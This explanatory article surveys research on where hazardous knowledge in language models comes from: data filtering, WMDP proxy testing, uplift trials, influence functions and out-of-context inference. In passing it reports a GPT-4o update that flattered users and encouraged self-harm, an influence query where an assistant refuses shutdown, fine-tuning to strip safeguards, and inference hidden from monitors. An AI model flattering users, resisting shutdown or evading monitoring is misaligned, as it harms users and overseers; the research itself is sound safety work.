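# Training data and hazardous knowledge in language models: where harmful capabilities come from, and whether models can be kept ignorant or misinformed

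## What does it mean for a model not to know something dangerous?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its parameters (also called weights), billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The model gets its knowledge from this text, including some that could help people do serious harm, for instance with pathogens or in attacks on computer systems. Researchers are still trying to find out which documents give a model such knowledge, whether they can keep a model ignorant of a hazardous subject or teach it falsehoods instead, and what that ignorance consists of inside the parameters.

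### Where the knowledge comes from

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained fairly small models on about 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from about 410 million web documents. Annealing, also called midtraining, is a short late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. They used another 50 billion tokens for this stage, half from the web and half from academic writing and worked examples of instructions. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests.

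Models seem to learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and it is hard to remove afterwards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use both findings to argue for intervening early. One early method is data filtering, which removes chosen text before the model trains on it. The later alternative is unlearning, which trains a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge.

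How much this matters depends on who holds the parameters. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on its own servers, so it can screen users' requests, block answers, and withdraw a faulty version. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update of its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can switch off any filter outside the parameters, and nobody can recall the copies. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has little control over it beyond deciding what its parameters contain.

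Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and serious harm. For gene therapy, scientists use viral vectors, which are viruses adapted to carry genes into cells, but *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) counts research on them as an emerging risk. The overlap is even greater in computer security, because defenders need to understand attacks. A model that lacks the hazardous part of a subject may therefore be less useful to people who do legitimate work in it.

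Knowledge is also different from capability, which is what a model can do when someone makes it try. A capability usually takes more than facts, since the model has to combine them in the right order. But the model may not need to have learned all of those facts in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A tendency (papers say "propensity") is what a model is inclined to do, such as writing toxic text or complying with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works differently on tendencies than on knowledge, because a model needs no precise information to be abusive, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small subset of the training documents.

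### The open questions

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, and several of them concern what a model learns. One is how the effect of data curation (choosing and filtering the training text) differs between kinds of harm. Filtering has cut models' knowledge of biological-risk topics in more than one study, but another team found that the form of filtering applied to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. Filters that cover a whole field of science or engineering seem to last better than filters aimed at toxicity, at compliance with harmful requests, or at narrow scientific topics. It is hard to compare results precisely because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. It is also unclear what filtering can do where harmful and beneficial capabilities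 are closely linked, as with hacking and the defence against it.

A second problem is how training data produces emergent capabilities, which are abilities that no single document teaches. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning suggest that models can draw conclusions from facts scattered through the training data, even when none of those facts are in the prompt. If so, a dangerous capability could in principle arise from documents that a filter had correctly judged harmless. Casper and colleagues also ask whether removing text on one subject changes what a model can do in another, and note that no theory yet predicts which capabilities will emerge from which data. In 2026, the international agenda for AI safety research also included tracing risky capabilities back to particular training examples, so that developers can assemble safer datasets.

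Instead of leaving a model ignorant of a hazardous procedure, developers might teach it a wrong version. They can do this by altering specific parameters or by fine-tuning on text that treats the false claim as true. Both methods have trouble generalising, so an edit may hold for one wording of a question and fail for another. Both are also hard to scale up and can interfere with other safeguards. Changing one fact should also change everything that follows from it, but often does not.

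### Four ways to get a recipe wrong

Suppose the cooks in one village thicken their soup with ground almonds. Someone asks a model what they use, and it answers "breadcrumbs". The model could have come to give that answer in several quite different ways.

A model that wrongly names breadcrumbs as the thickener in a village's soup may never have seen the recipe in training, and so have given the usual thickener for soups of this kind. Or the recipe may have appeared once or twice, and the model learned it too weakly for this question to elicit it, though a different wording or a few similar questions with their answers placed in front might. The model may also be able to produce the recipe, but have been taught by later training to refuse questions about this village's cooking or answer them badly. Finally, it may have trained on many documents that name breadcrumbs as the thickener, in which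 case the error should also appear in other answers, such as a shopping list or advice on whether the soup is safe for someone with a nut allergy.

A model that fails to state a dangerous fact may never have learned it, may have learned it but be unable to recall it, may know it but withhold it, or may believe a falsehood instead. "Know" and "believe" here refer to what the parameters encode and how the model uses it, and don't imply consciousness. These states can overlap, since training may implant a false recipe while the parameters still hold the true one.

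One wrong answer cannot distinguish the four states, because all of them produce the same word. A refusal is only slightly more informative, since a model can refuse to discuss a subject it knows nothing about. Even a correct answer is weak evidence if the question was easy to guess. The states differ in how the answers change with further training. A model that was never trained on the recipe has to learn it from scratch, while one that suppresses it may recover it after a little more training, sometimes on text unrelated to soup. Researchers call it deep ignorance when the knowledge is absent from the parameters and shallow ignorance when it is present but suppressed.

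If someone gets a model to state a dangerous fact without supplying it, and the model didn't just guess, then the model knew it, but failed attempts don't show that the model doesn't know it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks set only a lower bound on what a more determined adversary could extract. Some researchers therefore also examine a model's internal workings to tell whether the knowledge is absent or just hasn't been elicited.

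### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

A public exam on building weapons would itself be a hazard, so researchers test proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

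The questions test for hazardous knowledge indirectly, by asking about related material. Some cover a precursor, meaning research that comes before the dangerous step. Others cover a neighbour, meaning a topic close to what is sensitive, or a component, meaning one part of something that is harmful only when complete. The reasoning is that a model without this related knowledge probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too.

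The biology part, WMDP-Bio, is the one that matters most for research on filtering. Each question offers four answers, one of them correct, and the 1,273 questions fall under six topics:

- dual-use virology;
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, much of it historical;
- reverse genetics, the techniques for producing a virus from its known genetic sequence;
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, a field that studies how existing pathogens could become more transmissible or more virulent;
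- viral vector research;
- "expanding access", which concerns knowledge that could let more people obtain biological agents.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to reason through the steps. The first claim is weaker than it seems, because a model that withholds what it knows will also score low. For an open-weight model, withholding knowledge is very different from never having learned it.

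High scores can also mislead, because a test-taker can guess. Blind chance gives 25% on a four-choice test, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. People who write exams tend to take more care over the true answer, which can make it longer. If the options for the soup are "flour", "potato", "egg yolk" and "ground almonds, toasted first and added off the heat", a test-taker who has never heard of the village will pick the last.

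A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much this distorts a result. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. The longest-answer rule uses no biology, but its accuracy matches that of a model that knows 28% of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions. For the first, they gave three language models only the answer options, without the questions. The models still scored between 50% and 55%. One of them had a reported knowledge cutoff earlier than the benchmark's release, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its result. All three picked the right option for 405 questions, and removing these left the "robust" subset of 868. Some of the discarded questions may have been good ones, because a model might use knowledge to recognise the right option as the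 only true statement of the four. Some of the remaining questions may still be guessable in another way.

The second version drops the options altogether. In a cloze test (a fill-in-the-blank test) the model sees only the question, and the researchers compute how probable it finds each of the four answers in turn. For an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the score is

score(*a*) = (1/length of *a*) × Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁)

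and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. Questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, cannot take this form. Leaving out 197 of them gives a subset of 1,076.

The corrections lower every model's score, as these results from O'Brien and colleagues show (in per cent):

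| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | Robust subset (868) | Cloze subset (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own model, unfiltered data | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The Llama model, a small open-weight model from Meta, scores 26 points lower on the cloze version than on the full test. Part of that drop reflects guessing on the full test, but part arises because the cloze format is harder. The model cannot compare the options, and a person who knows a subject moderately well would also do worse without them. The choice of test can also change how models rank. Gemma-3 beats the unfiltered model by about eight points on the full set but only matches it on the cloze subset.

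A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed most of the exam-style text from its training data. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents on other subjects. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

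### From test scores to real harm

Even a perfectly fair version of WMDP-Bio would measure only factual recall. It does not test laboratory work or planning over weeks, and the model cannot search the web or run software. Newer tests fill some of these gaps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for example, sets biological tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its design principles favour automatic checks on the files an agent produces over human grading. These tasks are closer to practical work, but they are still done on a computer.

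The more direct approach is to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than without one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to leading models of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices using them did, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. The study was small, with 57 participants, all of whom knew which condition they were in.

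Results were different for physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study from the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory. Their tasks together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

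This result leaves open whether the models made a difference, because only nine people in the whole trial finished the sequence. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and by the team's own calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also smaller signs that the models helped. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and that group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. A pooled analysis done afterward estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

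Hong and colleagues suggest reasons why strong benchmark scores did not carry over to novices' performance. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The models also frequently recommended incorrect materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because both models and their users have become more capable since 2025.

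*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing figures such as 4.16 and 1.4 because the studies measure different things. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence that most of the danger disappears in laboratory work. The review recommends separate figures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a similar division, and reports that uplift in information is large and has stopped growing, uplift in design is substantial and still rising, and uplift across the whole chain of practical steps is low and uncertain. WMDP-Bio belongs in the information category.

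Proxy tests will stay in use regardless, because trials with human participants are, as *BioTIER* (2026) puts it, expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Somebody who trains a dozen filtered models cannot run an eight-week laboratory study on each. Both trials also compared people who had a model with people who had none, without varying what the models knew, so they cannot show how much of the uplift would disappear if a model had never learned hazardous biology.

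## Which training documents give a model a capability?

To keep a model ignorant of hazardous biology, a developer has to know which documents would give it that knowledge. Some are easy to spot, such as a review article on a dangerous virus. But a model might also learn from a patent, a forum thread or a textbook chapter on ordinary laboratory methods. Nobody can read the hundreds of millions of documents in a pretraining corpus to find them all.

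The method that needs the least compute is to count the documents that mention a fact and check whether models recall frequently mentioned facts more often. Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, usually by calculation from the finished model. Retraining gives the strongest evidence. Researchers remove the documents, train the model again and measure what has changed, which can take as much compute as the original training.

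### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each question in large trivia sets. For a question about where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, then tested models whose training text was public. The largest, BLOOM (176 billion parameters), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

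Counting the documents that mention both names is a crude way to measure relevance. When the team read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Counting both names still worked better than counting one. For questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of the names, such as Dante or Florence, would not have helped predict whether a model knew the answer.

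Questions about rare facts were not harder to understand. People who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on those with the fewest relevant training documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models. But reading an answer off a page is a different task from recalling it, so this test doesn't rule out other ways in which the questions might be harder.

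Later studies found the same pattern after much longer training and in newer models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows OLMo, a model with public training data, through its pretraining. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references, using an automated system to check them. Model size and the amount of training text on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family.

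In that result, model size and the frequency of a fact can partly substitute for each other, so a larger model may recall a fact from fewer documents. If a small model stays ignorant of a subject after training on a corpus, a larger model could still learn it from the same corpus. Switching to a different corpus is also unlikely to make much difference to which facts a model learns. Kandpal and colleagues compared five datasets that different groups had collected in different ways, and found that they supported the same facts to a similar extent, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

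*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, points out that most knowledge is rare in web text. Specialised hazardous details are probably rare too, but public counts are hard to find because many developers keep their training data private. Outsiders may still be able to estimate some frequencies. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical model that predicts how often terms occurred in the training data from how a language model represents them internally. When the researchers fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, its accuracy fell by only about five percentage points.

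*Beyond Scaling* (2025) argues that counts of occurrences are often imprecise predictors of what a model retains. Even an exact count treats a passing mention the same as a full explanation. It also can't show that the model learned from the counted documents, because a subject with many relevant documents usually has many related ones too, and the model may have learned from those.

### What happens at each exposure

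Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn individual facts. They wrote passages of invented facts, which could not have been in the models' earlier training data. One passage described the "fortieth government of Mars" and its political reforms. The team resumed pretraining on unfinished versions of OLMo, with one billion and seven billion parameters, and mixed these passages into the ordinary data. Some passages appeared only once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either as identical copies or reworded each time. After each step, the team used 1,800 fill-in-the-blank questions to measure the probability the model assigned to the right words.

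The probability rose right after the model trained on a passage, then fell as it trained on other text. If the model trained on the passage again before the gain had worn off, the new gain added to what was left. A model thus comes to recall a fact through many small gains, each followed by some loss.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains, its fall between step *t*₁ and a later step *t*₂ is roughly

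fall in *R* = *a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant *a* sets the speed of forgetting. In a version of the seven-billion-parameter model that had trained on about 500 billion tokens, it was 0.25 for exact sentences after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical copies gave bigger gains at each exposure, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two groups had reached similar levels.

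The larger model learned more from each exposure to a passage than the smaller one. But a version already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from a passage than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that long training on varied data helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts often enough for it to retain them.

They also propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact's appearances in training are so far apart that the model loses what it gained from each one before the next, it will never learn the fact, however long training goes on. For hazardous knowledge, this would mean that a filter doesn't have to catch every document, as long as the ones it misses are far enough apart. But the threshold is a hypothesis extrapolated from the forgetting curves, and they expect it to vary with how many similar or related facts the data contain. It may therefore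 be different for a fact about a real virus, which has many more related facts in the corpus than an invented Martian government does.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Besides how often facts appear in the training data, a developer needs to know how particular documents affect the model. The obvious measure is leave-one-out influence, which is the change in a model's loss on a test question when one example is missing from the training data. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and training lowers it.) Measuring influence for all *n* examples in a dataset takes *n* + 1 training runs, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). For the roughly 410 million web documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, that would be about 410 million pretraining runs.

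Influence functions, a technique from statistics, replace these runs with calculus. Instead of removing an example, they ask what would happen if it counted very slightly more in training. For an example *z* and some measure *f* of the model's behaviour, such as the log probability of a correct answer, the influence is

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ) · **H**⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on the example *z*. ∇ is a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

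- ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. Training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so with the minus sign this term gives the direction in which *z* pushes them.
- **H**⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the parameters in place and the push moves them only a little. Where it is flat, the same push moves them further.
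- ∇*f*(θ) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the measure *f*.

The result is a rate of change, so it has to be multiplied by the change in the example's weight. Each example in a dataset of *N* examples has weight 1/*N*, so removing one changes its weight by −1/*N*.

A model with a single parameter, θ, shows how this works. Suppose it estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number *z* is ½(*z* − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. The measure *f* is the estimate itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is also 1, so **H**⁻¹ = 1. The gradient of the loss on 6 is θ − 6 = −3, so the influence of 6 is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3.

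Removing the 6 changes its weight by −1/3, so the formula predicts that the mean will change by 3 × (−1/3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The predicted change is in the right direction but only two thirds of the true size, because the formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in weight. That is reasonable for a small change, but the 6 is a third of the data. With a million numbers instead of three, the error from removing one would be negligible.

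The method works well for simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reports a close match between predicted and actual changes for a basic classifier of handwritten digits. Language models are much harder, partly because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers stop training large models before that, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well.

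Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They treated the network's layers as independent, approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices, and left out the attention layers' parameters. They also narrowed the question, so that each training example's score estimates only how the finished parameters would shift if that example were given more weight while a penalty kept them near their current values. A document could therefore get a low score even if it mattered early in training by changing how the model's internal mechanisms formed.

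### Documents that state a fact and documents that show a method

Grosse and colleagues used their method to study where a model's answers come from, and the answers they examined seem to have come from the combined effect of many documents rather than a few. For most of their experiments, they searched at least ten million training sequences. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the model's answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries they plotted, no sequence reached that score, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

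The influential sequences resembled the query in different ways depending on the model's size. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences only shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one of them was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence, which a keyword search for "shut down" might have missed, was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks the crew just before ignition why they have to leave.

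Word order also mattered more than the team expected. A sequence had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. In the village soup example, a sentence that names the village before the almonds would help a model answer what the village uses, but would be little help in answering which village uses almonds.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared recalling a fact with working out an answer. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two Cohere models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. For every question, they ranked five million pretraining documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer. For the smaller model, those documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual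 questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found the answer to at least one step in the training data, but in documents that had not ranked among the 500 most influential. The influential documents tended to show a method instead. When the question asked for the slope of a line between two points, documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in equations or code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for the others too. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

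The team could search only a sample of the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that the models might instead retrieve mathematical answers from rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, since a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. The sample is a bigger problem for the factual results, because a fact may appear in only a few documents. Some of the larger model's questions were obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and Ruis and colleagues think this explains its lower figure. Other evidence suggests that larger models rely more on documents that state the fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which the most influential examples often did not state the fact, but this mismatch shrank as models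 grew.

If the difference between facts and methods also holds in biology, documents that state a hazardous fact are easier to filter out than documents that teach a model how to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. The documents that teach methods would mostly be ordinary scientific texts, and removing them would make the model worse at legitimate research. However, Ruis and colleagues studied only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, so their findings may not apply to laboratory planning. A model may also infer a hazardous fact from scattered documents that never state it, and a search for the stated fact would miss those documents.

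### Do the estimates hold up?

An influence score is a prediction that can be tested by changing the training data and retraining the model. Grosse and colleagues did not do this for their language models because retraining would have taken too much computation. They checked that their scores for the 810-million-parameter model agreed with a slower method of answering the same narrower question. Ruis and colleagues ran a more direct test on a smaller scale. They removed influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model, then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

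Results for pretraining are less encouraging. *STRIDE* (2026) presents a new attribution method and compares it with older ones on models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The researchers built 256 subsets of the pretraining data and measured the correlation between each method's scores and the subsets' effects on 500 test examples, with 1 being a perfect match. TracIn, an older method that compares the gradients of training and test examples, reached between 0.09 and 0.15. A method based on similarity between the model's internal representations stayed at about 0.07. *STRIDE* outperformed all the methods it was compared with, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

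For larger models, researchers often use checks that take less compute. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies attribution to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and about 100,000 sequences of web text. For each of 500 queries, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked sequence and measured whether the expected text became more probable. This test is quick, but it only shows the effect of training on the text once more. Someone designing a filter needs to know whether the model would have learned the same thing from other documents if that text had never been there.

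Attribution of hazardous knowledge is at an earlier stage. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, includes a biosecurity experiment. Its developers fine-tuned one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on strongly filtered data, using 130 million tokens, mostly from the biology documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark. They then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the "robust" subset of WMDP-Bio, the questions that are harder to guess. To check the estimates, they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and trained again. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

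The text selected by the scores therefore mattered about 20 times as much as random text. But the absolute effect was modest, since a rise of 0.062 in the loss makes the right answer only about 6% less probable on average. The remaining 90% of the tokens may have contained much of the same knowledge. The test also used a short fine-tuning run on concentrated biology text. In pretraining, such text would be a small fraction of a far larger corpus and much harder to find.

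### When many documents carry the same fact

Suppose a thousand documents contain the village's almond recipe, and a model must train on about fifty of them to recall it. Removing any one document leaves 999, so the model answers as before. Each document therefore has almost no influence, and the sum of all thousand influences is also close to zero. A developer could remove 900 of the documents and see no change, but a model trained without any of them could not recall the recipe.

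The influences of individual documents can also add up to more than their combined effect. If one document says that a certain family's soup contains almonds and another says which village the family comes from, the model may need both to answer a question about the village. If either is removed, the model can't answer, so each gets full credit and the total is twice the real effect.

Standard influence functions miss both patterns. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that they estimate the influence of a group of documents by adding up the individual estimates, which ignores interactions between the documents. The paper proposes a correction, but measuring the group's influence exactly still requires retraining the model without it.

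Removing a large group causes a further error even without any interaction of this kind. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that removing a fixed fraction of the data is a large change, while the formula is meant for small ones. In the example of the mean, removing both 2 and 6 lowers the true estimate from 3 to 1, but the formula predicts a fall only to about 2.3. Whichever numbers are removed in this example, the predicted change equals the true change multiplied by the fraction of the data that remains, here one third.

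A filter that removed only documents with high individual scores would therefore tend to keep the knowledge that the corpus repeats most often. The studies of frequency found that models also recall this knowledge best. The filter might remove a few unusual documents while leaving a thousand ordinary ones that teach the same thing.

It makes more sense to score documents in groups. A developer could use attribution to learn which kinds of document contribute to a hazardous capability, train a classifier to find them throughout the corpus, and remove them all. *TiKMiX* (2025) estimates influence for entire domains of text, because scoring individual examples takes too much compute at the scale of pretraining. It uses these estimates to choose a better mixture of training data, but the same calculation could in principle compare how much each source adds to a hazardous capability. Domains are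 broad, though, and removing all of virology to get rid of a few dangerous topics would also remove a great deal of useful knowledge.

Attribution takes a lot of computation, which is another reason to use it for designing a filter and to do the filtering itself with a method that needs less. According to Ruis and colleagues, ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. A filter has to decide whether to keep each document, and a hazardous subject involves many questions.

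### Retraining without the documents

Retraining avoids these problems because it measures the effect of the whole group at once, including any overlap between documents. Kandpal and colleagues used it to check whether their counts reflected cause and effect. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web dataset. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, removed every document relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on the rest.

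The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models did about equally badly, because the first had hardly learned those facts. The experiment therefore supports the link between documents and recall for common facts, but provides little evidence about rare ones. If a hazardous fact appears in only a few documents, testing a small model may not show whether a filter works, because the model would fail the question with or without the filter.

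The experiment also shows how hard it is to make a clean comparison. Removing the documents cut C4 by about 30%, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The team allowed for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed. A better design would replace the removed text with harmless text of the same length and quality or, as *Bergson* did, compare the result with a model trained after the same amount of text was removed at random.

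Predicting a filter's effect from the text it removes, without retraining a model, is also risky. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of two public datasets, varying the data's age, sources and filtering. Removing low-quality text improved performance across the tasks they tested, despite leaving less training data, but it also made the models produce more toxic text. They concluded that they could not predict the effects of filtering from the characteristics of the text.

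Retraining shows that a group of documents mattered, but not which documents in the group were responsible. A single document would rarely make a measurable difference, because even two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models if they start from different random parameters. The result is also specific to one model size and training recipe. Larger models learn more from each exposure, so documents that a small model can do without, or cannot learn from, may matter in a larger one.

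Almost no one can train the largest models repeatedly, so most retraining experiments use small models, or fine-tuning in place of pretraining. Casper and colleagues warn that even the developer of a large model may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. They argue that the most useful evidence about risk would come from testing realistic changes to the training data of frontier models, including tests of how much data a dangerous capability requires and how that amount changes with scale.

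## Can a dangerous capability come from harmless-looking documents?

A filter checks documents one at a time, so it doesn't check what the documents it keeps imply together. O'Brien and colleagues' filter passed nearly 92% of pretraining documents after only searching them for listed terms. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues point out in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that a developer could delete every statement of a hazardous fact and still leave evidence for it elsewhere, such as in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

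Suppose a filter removes every document that gives the village's almond soup recipe. A shop's accounts may still show that the village buys almonds by the sack before each feast. A travel diary may describe the soup as pale and slightly sweet, and a leaflet may warn visitors with nut allergies not to eat it. Someone who read all three could guess the main ingredient.

A model that made the same guess would be inferring a withheld fact. It might also compose the recipe from permitted skills, such as grinding nuts and thickening a hot liquid without lumps. Or it might transfer knowledge from a related field, such as the cooking of a similar village in the next valley. The evidence is fairly good for inference in artificial settings and mixed for composition, and there is very little on transfer.

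### Inferring a withheld fact

Treutlein and colleagues tested out-of-context reasoning by asking models about something that neither the prompt nor any training document stated. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and wrote thousands of short examples, most giving the distance from one of these cities to a known city. One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually shows which point is correct. To avoid giving the answer away, the team used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one.

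Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 25,000 examples each, roughly 5,000 per hidden city. None of these examples included a question about names or food. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

The same model failed when the team put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer. The team concludes that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and calculating when asked. If so, a developer who monitored only the model's answers would not see any reasoning to flag.

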